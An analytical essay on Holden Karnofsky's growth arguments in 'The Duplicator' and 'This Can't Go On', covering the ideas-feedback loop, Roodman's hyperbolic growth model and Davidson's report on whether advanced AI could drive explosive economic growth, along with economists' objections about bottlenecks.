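# Holden Karnofsky's growth arguments in "The Duplicator" and "This Can't Go On"

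## The Duplicator: how copying people would speed up growth

Holden Karnofsky published *The Duplicator* and *This Can't Go On* on the blog Cold Takes in July and August 2021. *The Duplicator* argues that a machine for instantly copying people would make the world economy grow faster than it ever has. *This Can't Go On* argues that growth of even 2% a year cannot last another ten thousand years, so stagnation, explosion or collapse must eventually come. Both essays belong to a series on the idea that this century could be the most important of all time, because a civilization confined to Earth might become a stable one spread across the galaxy. Karnofsky thinks this could happen through advanced AI or "digital people", which are detailed computer simulations of human minds. Both could be copied, and *The Duplicator* examines that property on its own.

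In 2021 Karnofsky was co-head of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The economics behind the essays comes from the same organization. David Roodman, a researcher there, had fitted a mathematical model to world output since 10,000 BCE. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, then examined whether growth could pass 30% a year by 2100, and thanks Karnofsky for prompting the investigation. Outside economists such as Chad Jones and Anton Korinek commented on drafts, but Karnofsky still relies mainly on a colleague's study for the claim that growth would accelerate.

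Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It has lately grown by about 3% a year. Growth at a constant percentage is exponential, and its doubling time stays the same (about 23 years at 3%). Growth accelerates when the percentage itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Davidson calls GWP growth "explosive" when it exceeds 30% a year, a rate at which GWP doubles in under three years. Productivity is output per unit of labor and capital, where capital includes machines, energy sources and nearly everything else that is not labor.

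### The thought experiment

The Duplicator comes from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, in which Calvin walks in and two identical Calvins walk out. In Karnofsky's version, a copy is an adult with all the memories and skills of the original, unlike a biological clone, which starts as a baby. A copy can also start from an earlier state of the person. People can make as many copies as they like, but each has a noticeable cost.

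Copying people would make scarce talent plentiful. Copies of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, could work at every level of the company and make the decisions he would make. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for, and could also train as physicists or computer scientists. Karnofsky thinks much of today's economy consists of people saving time for such individuals.

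This is plausible, but by itself it would only raise the level of output. If copying the best people made every firm and laboratory twice as productive, output would double and then grow at its old rate. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, draws this distinction for better education and for removing barriers that keep talented people out of suitable jobs. Both contributed a good deal to American growth after 1950, but the gains from both must eventually run out. Karnofsky's larger claim, that growth itself would keep speeding up, needs a separate mechanism.

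### The ideas loop

That mechanism is a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Karnofsky illustrates it with a cartoon in which two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles production, so output rises from 2 to 8 units, enough for eight people. Those eight people have eight ideas, each worth only a 50% increase, and output rises to 8 × 1.5^8, or about 205 units. Growth speeds up even though each idea adds less, because there are four times as many ideas. If each of the eight ideas had added only 19%, output would still have quadrupled, as it did in the first round.

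The example is simplified, since no real idea doubles the world's food. It illustrates how progress depends on both the number of people thinking and the difficulty of thinking of something new. Karnofsky says in a footnote that progress speeds up only if population grows faster than that difficulty.

Economists call an input to production accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people can invest part of what they produce in more machines. Population was too, as long as food limited family size. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, a property that the economist Paul Romer put at the center of growth theory in 1990. In Jones's example, equipping a million workers with computers takes a million computers, but someone has to write a spreadsheet program only once. Twice as many people with twice as many machines can therefore produce twice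 as much with the existing stock of ideas, and if that stock also grows, output more than doubles. When all these inputs are accumulable, the extra output leads to more of each of them, and growth accelerates.

The loop broke around 1880, when people in rich countries began having fewer children as they grew richer, a change known as the demographic transition. More output then made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. Karnofsky proposes that the Duplicator would restore the loop, because population would again rise with output. A copy could start work the same day, whereas a child takes years of a parent's time and about two decades to become a worker.

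Davidson thinks a growing scarcity of good ideas in the twentieth century was probably not the main reason acceleration stopped. In his report's growth models, output accelerates whenever it creates new labor, even if research gets harder as steeply as recent data suggest, but it does not accelerate when population grows independently of output, even if research gets harder much more gently. Whether the loop drove growth before 1880 is a separate question, raised by Roodman's curve, and remains in dispute.

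### When copying makes growth accelerate

A small model shows what the argument requires. Let output Y depend on productivity A, on the number of people L, and on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × L^(1−g)

The number g, between 0 and 1, is the weight of land in production. If g is 0.1, doubling the population at unchanged productivity multiplies output by about 1.87 instead of 2, because each person has less land to work with. (The formula leaves out capital, which would change the details but not the shape of the result.) Productivity grows as people find ideas:

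growth rate of A = d × L^k × A^(−b)

Here d is a constant that sets the scale. The number k is 1 if twice as many people find twice as many ideas, and lower if they get in one another's way. The number b measures how fast ideas get harder to find as productivity rises. With b = 3, doubling productivity cuts the percentage gain from a given research effort to an eighth.

Endogenous growth models explain where technology comes from instead of assuming its rate of progress. Romer's model in effect sets b to zero, so a constant number of researchers keeps productivity growing at a constant rate forever, and twice as many researchers make it grow twice as fast. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) presents evidence that contradicts this. It compares American productivity growth since the 1930s with research spending, converted into an effective number of researchers.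 That number had risen 23-fold, while productivity growth was flat or falling. The paper estimates that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. Models with b above zero, in which steady progress needs a steadily growing number of researchers, are called semi-endogenous.

In a world without the Duplicator, population grows at a rate n regardless of output. Productivity can grow steadily only if L^k rises as fast as A^b, so productivity growth settles at kn/b. With k = 1, b = 3.1 and population growing 1% a year, productivity grows about 0.3% a year. Jones arrives at a similar number for the United States, where he attributes 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% annual growth in income per person to population growth. The rest came from sources that cannot continue indefinitely. In *One Cold Link*, a later post about Jones's paper, Karnofsky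 finds the reasoning sensible but warns that it is not settled science. More recent theory, such as *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), keeps the dependence on population. A table in *The Duplicator* lists "constant growth" for the period since the demographic transition, but in these models that holds only as long as the number of researchers keeps rising.

Now let people make new people out of output, and suppose that each unit of output supports a set number of them. Output per person, A × L^(−g), then stays constant, so A must rise in step with L^g. Putting this into the equation for ideas gives

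growth rate of A = d × L^(k−bg)

which increases with population whenever k is larger than bg, or equivalently whenever k/b exceeds g. The condition has a simple reading. In the long run, 1% more people add k/b percent to productivity through their ideas and take away g percent by crowding the land. If the ideas are worth more than the crowding costs, each round of copying makes the next one faster.

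Bloom and colleagues estimate b at 3.4 for the whole American economy, taking k as 1, so the weight of land would have to be below 0.29. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the estimate from the later, published version of their paper as 3.1, which raises the limit to 0.32. Its own re-estimate of k/b is about 0.25, which would lower the limit to 0.25. Davidson derives the same condition from a model of Michael Kremer's and finds it plausible. Elsewhere in his report he uses a weight of 0.1 for fixed resources, well below all three limits. The condition might fail in a peasant economy, where land matters much more.

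Erdil and colleagues could not estimate k and b separately because research effort and productivity have risen so closely together, but the condition needs only their ratio, k/b. Sixty-six years of data carried about as much information on the separate values as three independent observations. A more serious problem for the argument is that the same data could not statistically exclude k = 0, which would mean that measured research effort has no effect on productivity. Few people would believe that k is literally zero, but the failure to exclude it means that confidence in k/b comes largely from the theory.

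A newer dispute is about the value of b. Bloom and colleagues infer it from the gap between research effort and growth, so anything else that slows growth will look like a shortage of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents across American firms and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm's patents also rose with its productivity about as reliably at the end of the period as at the start, while growth from other causes weakened. Patents cover only some ideas, as they acknowledge. If they are right, copying scientists would yield more ideas than the usual value of b implies, which supports Karnofsky's argument. But copying scientists would do less about whatever else has been slowing growth, such as regulation or market structure, and these obstacles, which are not in the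 equations, might limit the stronger feedback loop.

### Karnofsky's spreadsheet

Karnofsky also gives a worked example in a footnote. One hundred people produce 100 units, and making one copy takes 10 units. They also have five new ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. After a year there are 110 people producing 1.05 units each, for a total of 115.5 units, which is enough to make another 11.55 copies.

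Later growth depends on whether productivity growth stays at 5% a year or rises with the population, and Karnofsky's wording leaves this open. Year 2 brings "another 5% productivity growth", which suggests a fixed rate. But if 100 people have five ideas, 110 people should have five and a half. The table shows total output under both assumptions, and in a version where ideas also get harder to find.

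| Year | Productivity growth fixed at 5% | Productivity growth proportional to population | Proportional, with b = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 115.5 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 134.0 | 134.6 | 133.7 |
| 4 | 156.2 | 158.7 | 155.1 |
| 10 | 438.6 | 607.2 | 409.2 |

The two columns are nearly identical for the first few years, then diverge. If productivity growth is fixed at 5% a year, population grows faster every year because each person can pay for more copies. Output doubles annually after about 45 years, but it remains finite at every date. If productivity growth is instead proportional to population, population and productivity speed up each other's growth, and output would become infinite after about 14 years if they grew continuously instead of in yearly steps.

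Neither reading matches the research on ideas very well. If productivity growth is fixed at 5%, the extra people don't speed up discovery, so half of the loop is missing. The proportional version includes the loop but sets b to zero, the assumption that Bloom and colleagues rejected. In the last column, which corrects this, productivity growth falls from 5% to a little over 4% before the growing population raises it again, while output growth rises throughout, from 15.5% in the first year to 19% in the ninth. Because the example contains no land, output in this version would also reach infinity at a finite date, but later. The footnote's conclusion therefore still holds after the correction, although growth accelerates more slowly.

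Karnofsky predicts that the economy could double every year or even every month before it runs short of atoms or energy. Those limits would keep output from becoming infinite.

### Cheap copies and willing people

The condition k/b > g does not include the cost of a copy, but that cost determines how soon growth speeds up dramatically. In the footnote, a copy costs ten years of one person's initial output, and the hundred people spend everything they produce on copies and nothing on food. If they saved a more ordinary 20%, they could afford two copies in the first year, and output would grow by 7.1% instead of 15.5%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives a cost threshold for AI workers in a model with no new ideas. Growth exceeds 30% a year if adding the equivalent of one worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people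 save. At a saving rate of 20%, the threshold is roughly $15,000. A human copy would have to meet a similar threshold, and would also need food and housing. Karnofsky's "noticeable" cost could be above or below that threshold.

People may not want to copy themselves. The demographic transition happened in countries that could afford more children than ever, so we can't assume that people will turn wealth into copies just because they can. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, a follow-up in the same series, offers some motives for copies to cooperate: they may share the original's goals, be paid with a pleasant retirement, or regard original and copy as the same person. Perhaps a better answer is that most people don't need to agree. A copy starts with the original's mental state, including the willingness to make copies. If one person in a hundred is willing, and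 that person and all the resulting copies each make one more every year, there are 128 of them after seven years, against 99 of everyone else. Without an effective ban, reluctance would delay the loop more than prevent it. Karnofsky mentions an unpleasant form this could take, a race in which people copy themselves in the hope of taking over the population.

A less obvious weakness is that copies of one person might think alike. A thousand Doudnas with the same training may pursue many of the same hunches, which would lower k in the model. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a fairly strong effect of this kind even among ordinary researchers. With b at 3.1 and land at 0.1, the loop would still accelerate as long as k stayed above 0.31, even if the copies wasted a good deal of effort. Karnofsky expects them to specialize in different fields, which would reduce the overlap.

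Explosive growth would not necessarily make anyone richer. The derivation above assumes that each unit of output supports a fixed number of people, so GWP could grow a thousandfold while output per person stayed the same. Output per person does rise in the footnote's example, and doubles by year 10 in the proportional version, but only because the example has no land that could become crowded and the hundred people and their copies consume nothing. The outcome would depend on how each year's output was divided between supporting people already alive and making more of them. Karnofsky considers both an end to material need and the dystopian race possible, and the growth equations give no reason to expect one over the other.

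## Whether past growth followed the same loop

Karnofsky argues from history as well as theory. Both essays present explosive growth as the continuation of a trend thousands of years old, and both take that trend from Roodman's model. If the ideas loop drove growth until the demographic transition, the Duplicator would restart a process that has already worked once. Otherwise, the growth equations have much less evidence behind them.

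### Roodman's curve

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman studied a series for GWP that runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took as bare subsistence. Maddison also estimated incomes for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and several later dates. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), assumes that income per person rose and fell with population, so most of the GWP series essentially tracks population. As a result, average income in the series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, a period that includes the Black Death, although historians think that average income rose in Europe.

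The core of the model is one equation:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Y is GWP, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The solution is

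Y(t) = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

where T is a date set by the starting size of the economy. As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and output becomes infinite. This happens for any B above 0. To see why, consider how long each doubling takes. With B at 0.55, every doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. GWP doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, so the next doubling would take 13 years, then 9, then 6, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years.

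Roodman added random shocks to this equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. Of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE and some had not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of such simulations. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, plus or minus 16 years. Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year of 30% growth and got a median of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

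These dates hardly change if the ancient figures are all too high or all too low. When Roodman scaled the oldest figures up or down by a factor of 2.7, and later ones by less, the median moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it would not detect an error in a single period that made growth appear to speed up afterward.

The model fits the last two centuries less well. When Roodman fitted it only to data from before 1820, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of predictions from earlier data, which Roodman takes as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

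This error for recent years matters more for the 2047 date. In the solution above, the growth rate is 1/(B × (T − t)), which gives 6.5% for 2019, about twice the actual rate. Davidson noticed the same problem and made the model start from a realistic rate. Starting at 3.5% moved the median date for 30% growth to about 2075, and starting at 2%, the recent rate in rich countries, moved it to 2110 or later.

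The demographic transition is a good reason to expect the model to overpredict. The model's equation has only one variable, but Roodman justifies it with larger models in which output creates more of every input, including people. Since the transition, more output no longer leads to more people. The 2047 date is therefore extrapolated from a feedback loop that has stopped, and is at best a guide to how fast the economy might grow if something restarted it.

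### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He thinks an infinity shows that a model has left out something important. New inventions take time to spread, for example, so real growth happens in finite steps. Allowing for this would rule out infinity, but output could still become enormous. Johansen and Sornette had found in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that population and economic output both pointed to a singularity around 2052, which they similarly interpreted as the sign of an abrupt change of regime.

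Natural resources make a bigger difference. Roodman simulated an economy with technology, capital, people and skills, then added a stock of resources that renewed itself slowly and that production used up. The extra resources brought the explosion forward by about a thousand years, but the booming economy then exhausted them and output fell to zero. We can't use the simulation to estimate how likely a collapse is, because Roodman chose the numbers for illustration and the simulated people do nothing about the coming shortage. It shows that the same feedback can end in either explosion or collapse. For Roodman, this instability is the main lesson of the infinities, and steady growth needs special assumptions.

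### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois made a similar projection in *Science*, fitting the same type of curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. Their value of B was about 1. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might become better at surviving. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that date was von Foerster's birthday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula, population would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

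The date has now passed. UN projections, reported in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), put the population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, with growth of 0.83% for the year. The 1960 formula gives about 480 billion for that day. The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The forecast failed because people chose to have fewer children. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for families of little more than two children, but they thought this would require deliberate population control, which their equation left out.

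The formula's failure took a long time to show. Population growth peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*), yet the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections remained fairly accurate until about 1993. A curve fitted to totals can apparently stay fairly accurate for thirty years after the process behind it has changed. GWP has slowed less than population because people have also become richer, but its shortfall since 1990 could be an early sign of the same kind of failure.

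### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

The economist Michael Kremer published the standard explanation of the curve in 1993. His model is a version of the ideas loop, and it implies that population growth was speeding up long before the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, looked for this earlier acceleration and found almost no reliable evidence. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman uses the same source as Kremer for that period.

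Even taken at face value, the figures do not settle the question. When Garfinkel fitted Roodman's type of equation to population before 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean no acceleration, and stops just short of Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological studies that track population by counting radiocarbon-dated remains. These suggest that population surged when intensive farming began in a region, but Garfinkel gives a one-in-three chance that they don't help decide between the two views.

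Garfinkel favors a "phase transition" over a smooth curve, with the Industrial Revolution changing how growth worked. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals, and fossil fuels removed that limit. Most prominent economic historians tell some version of this story. It also fits with industrialization beginning in Britain, even though China was about as advanced and had some thirty times as many people. I don't think Britain's lead refutes Kremer, because his loop works across all the regions that share ideas, but the loop doesn't explain why Britain came first.

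In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that growth must have sped up at some point. If the economy grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years, but the usual estimates show population growing only about fortyfold in that time. Christiano concedes that this depends heavily on the figure for the year 1. If the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold, which is much closer to the estimates, and most of the acceleration disappears.

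Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong hypothesis. Garfinkel had asked whether growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1, but any B above 0 leads to infinity. Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism". It defends the prediction of infinity but not its date, which depends on B. At a growth rate of 3%, the time left is 1/(0.03 × B) years: 33 years if B is 1, 61 if it is 0.55, and 333 if it is 0.1. The data before 1700 cannot distinguish a B of 0.1 from zero. An estimate as high as Roodman's therefore depends heavily on the growth of the last few centuries, which a single phase transition would also explain.

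Kremer also had evidence that does not depend on world totals. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Europeans arrived, around 1500 and later, and they did. Eurasia and Africa ranked first, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. Chance alone would put five regions in this order once in 120 times. But the regions also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate. The comparison supports the link between population and ideas but provides little evidence about whether growth accelerated smoothly. Roodman considered fitting the model to separate regions but found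 the records for the Americas and Africa too short and uncertain.

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson offered an alternative to the smooth curve in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. Hanson describes history as a few long periods of steady growth, first under hunting, then farming, then industry, each more than a hundred times as fast as the last. If another mode followed the same pattern, the economy would double every two weeks or less. This is even more dramatic than Roodman's projection, but it extrapolates from just two transitions. Hanson's equations also treat every future mode as having grown unnoticed since the beginning, and Roodman objects that no theory explains when a new one should appear.

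### How much of Karnofsky's conclusion survives

Karnofsky responded to this dispute in *A note on historical economic growth*. He calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth, and argues that his main conclusions would survive in weaker form if history turned out to be a series of growth modes, which is true of some of them.

Growth is far faster now than it was under farming, whether it sped up gradually or in a jump. So Karnofsky's answer works either way against people who dismiss explosive growth because they think growth has always been constant. Garfinkel thinks that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%.

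If past growth did not accelerate smoothly, the theory behind the Duplicator loses more support than the note suggests. Karnofsky treats the historical fit as additional support for growth models that stand without it, and whether k/b > g holds does not depend on what happened in 5000 BCE. But modern research data could not rule out a k of zero, and the long historical record was one of the few independent reasons to think that extra researchers matter. Without a smooth acceleration, the remaining historical support is mainly Kremer's five regions.

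The argument is weakest on timing. Karnofsky guesses that a replacement for Roodman's projection, such as Hanson's, would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. But he admits there are no strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern. Two past jumps in growth make a third believable, but they don't show whether to expect it in 2050 or 2500. Any forecast for this century has to come from evidence about the technology that would restart the loop.

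## From copied people to AI workers: Davidson's report and economists' objections

The Duplicator stands in for AI that can do human work. An AI system is software, so running another copy takes only more computing hardware, which companies can buy with their earnings. In his 2021 report, Davidson finds explosive growth from such AI plausible but puts its probability well below 50%, and some of the economists who reviewed the report thought it even less likely.

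### AI as labor and AI as capital

Davidson first imagines that Google announces robots that can do any job for less than a human worker costs. Total labor is then people plus robots, and companies can turn output into more robots. More output again leads to more labor, as it did before the demographic transition, and the ideas loop restarts with AI systems in place of people. This requires AI that can replace people in nearly everything, including scientific research, starting companies and running factories.

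Davidson also treats AI as a kind of machine. At present, adding machines helps less and less because there are too few people to use them. A billion good laptops would raise the world's output, but after ten billion, another billion would add very little. If AI can operate the laptops, the shortage of people matters less. Many growth models then predict explosive growth once the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other, rises above 1. At zero, firms need the two in fixed proportions, and above 1, enough machines can replace any worker. For growth to stay higher, AI must keep taking over tasks or take over all of them, because automating some tasks and then stopping raises growth only temporarily.

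With full automation, growth could be fast even if technology stopped improving. Output would be A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is what each unit of machinery produces in a year, so

growth rate = saving rate × A − depreciation rate

If people save 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, 30% annual growth requires A to be 1.75, meaning that a dollar's worth of machinery produces $1.75 of output a year. The figure for the United States today is roughly 40 cents, even with people operating the machines. So replacing every worker is not enough for explosive growth unless the replacement machines are also cheap or very productive.

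### Davidson's probabilities

In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more. He multiplies a chance of over 30% that human-level AI arrives in time by a chance of over one third that it then makes growth explosive. His central estimate is about 25%, which he calls unstable. He considers stagnation more likely, with a central estimate of about 40% and a lower bound of 25%. By stagnation he means that by 2100 the world economy doubles only every 50 years or so (about 1.4% growth a year). Without advanced AI, slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers while ideas kept getting harder to find.

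The estimate for AI itself is the most out of date. Davidson had forecasts of human-level AI by 2100 ranging from about 20%, based on his own comparison with past technologies, to 80%, from his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Given what AI can now do, 30% looks low. With 90% instead, the same multiplication gives about a 30% chance of explosive growth. Most of the disagreement is now about what human-level AI would do to the economy.

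Economists' long-run forecasts were far lower. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, experts expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. But the survey gave them only twentieth-century growth figures and did not mention AI. The experts also rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

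### Benjamin Jones on history and cheap output

In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, the economist Benjamin Jones calls 30% growth very unlikely. (He is not Chad Jones, with whom he and Philippe Aghion wrote a standard paper on AI and growth.) Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and might do so again. Benjamin Jones answers that the ratio depends entirely on the starting figure. If growth had started at 0.03%, the rise would have been hundredfold, and if it had started at zero, the rise would have been infinite. He concludes that we can reliably infer from history only a rise of about three percentage points.

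Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument. He replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. This is a fair answer to anyone who rules out 30% growth because it has never happened, but it gives no reason to expect such growth.

Benjamin Jones's other main objection is that whatever an economy gets good at making becomes a small part of it. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Yet agriculture, once about half of American GDP, is now a couple of percent, because food became cheap and people spent their money on other things. Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that if farm productivity doubled again tomorrow, GDP would barely change. AI could likewise make legal advice or software cheap and shrink its share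 of GDP.

Davidson expected large gains before that happened, because first-rate expertise is scarce and many people would want more of it. He also pointed out that some people already consume $1 million in goods and services a year, while average output per person is about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to the $1 million level would take about 18 years of 30% growth and not much new infrastructure. Benjamin Jones objected that prices would fall as soon as the quantity rose, and that poor countries already fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption or conflict, which AI would not obviously fix. Davidson answered that a shortage of skills also holds these countries back, and that AI could supply the missing skills directly.

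Experiments also take time. If an AI physicist needs a larger particle collider to test a theory, the test has to wait until someone builds it. Davidson considers such delays one of the strongest objections, but he thinks there is less than a 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth. He and Benjamin Jones ended up closer to agreement than they began, with Jones conceding that a decade or so of 30% growth was more plausible than a century of it, which would multiply income by 250 billion.

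### Korinek on growth that GDP would miss

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek thought an early draft of Davidson's report focused too much on labor, when what matters is the combined return to all accumulable inputs. Davidson rewrote it accordingly.

Korinek also doubted that GWP would reflect an AI takeoff. He imagined two islands that trade with each other, one populated by humans and the other by AIs. The humans sell oil and buy remarkable services, but those services are a small part of what they consume, and the price of energy keeps rising. Output on the AI island nearly doubles every year while human GDP grows modestly. He considered something like this a central scenario.

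His objection points to a difference between AI and the Duplicator. A copied person's food and rent count toward GWP as consumption, while the electricity an AI system uses is a cost of producing something else. A million copied people would therefore raise GWP just by living as others do, but a million AI workers would raise it only if they produced things that people buy or that count as investment, such as new data centers. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI cannot also speed up research. Like Davidson, they add that raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply GDP without any new technology.

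### How much a bottleneck allows

A bottleneck is an essential task that is hard to speed up. Suppose that a product takes ten hours of work and AI can take over eight of them. If AI does its part instantly, the same workers can make five times as much, and no more. In general, if s is the share of work that AI can't do and the rest becomes x times as productive, output relative to today is

1 / ((1 − s)/x + s)

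With s at 20%, output rises to 3.6 times today's level when x is 10 and 4.8 times when x is 100, but it never exceeds 5 times, however large x gets.

A fivefold rise still leaves room for about six years of 30% growth, since 1.3^6 is 4.8. Davidson answers the bottleneck objection in the same way, arguing that a task people must always do can take a long time to dominate the economy and that growth may be explosive until then. But 30% growth gets harder to sustain, because x has to reach 1.4 after one year, about 11 after five years and about 110 after six. If the fivefold gain takes 30 years to arrive, growth averages only 5.5%.

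The cap also depends on how badly people need the tasks that AI can't do. Benjamin Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold increase from the same assumption. Both results follow from a formula in Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*:

output relative to today = (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

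Here s is the share of GDP that AI leaves untouched and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson used a σ of two thirds, and Benjamin Jones's figure implies about 0.37.

| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | AI does half the economy | AI does four fifths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, used by Jones and Tonetti | 1.35 times today's output | 2.0 times |
| 0.37, implied by Benjamin Jones | 1.5 times | 2.6 times |
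| 0.50, same cap as the example above | 2 times | 5 times |
| 0.67, used by Davidson | 4 times | 25 times |

The table covers most of the range between the optimists' and the sceptics' views, and the evidence does not show which row is right. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, but these measure substitution between capital and labor as a whole. That is usually easier than substitution between tasks, because firms can move a task from workers to machines.

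The formula also assumes that nobody moves into the tasks AI can't do. Erdil and Besiroglu instead let displaced workers and equipment move to those tasks. With σ at 0.5 and 10% of tasks not automated, output rises a hundredfold, compared with tenfold if nobody moves. They warn that this result assumes practically unlimited AI. All the world's computing hardware at the time they wrote could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

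Their review, first published in 2023 and revised in 2024, puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent this, partly because England failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad between the 1780s and the 1840s. But that precedent concerns the spread of a technology between countries, so it is weaker evidence about whether hospitals and courts will let AI do their work.

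### Why past automation did not speed up growth

Machines have been taking over human tasks for more than a century while American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, made this the center of his case in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks every year, and the people they replace move to the remaining tasks. If each task needs 1% more work every year because ideas get harder to find, progress stays steady. Growth becomes explosive only if automation gets much faster or becomes complete.

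Besiroglu agreed, and expected both. He argued that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required costly changes to everything around them, while AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once. Clancy replied that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow it down. Crops take time to grow, many professions require a license, and some knowledge exists only in the heads of people doing the job. Besiroglu thought AI could get around many such delays, for example by testing a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year.

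Assuming AI can do most or all human tasks, Clancy put the chance of at least a decade of roughly 20% growth at 10% to 20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%. Clancy called such growth "pretty unlikely" in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, which announced the debate. The growth economist Dietrich Vollrath, who had commented on Davidson's report, subtitled his July 2023 post on whether AI will cause explosive growth "You don't even need to read this. The answer is No."

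The history of automation is strong evidence that partial automation can go on for a long time without accelerating growth, but much weaker evidence about full automation, which nobody has tried. Clancy's case therefore depends mostly on the little bottlenecks, and he is right that they add up. Besiroglu could have an answer to each one and still underestimate their combined effect.

### Weak links and automated research

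Jones and Tonetti, who call bottlenecks "weak links", use the bottleneck argument to make a forecast. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so even infinitely productive software would add at most about 2% to output at a σ of 0.5 or less. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the share they assign to cognitive work, would add less than a fifth to output.

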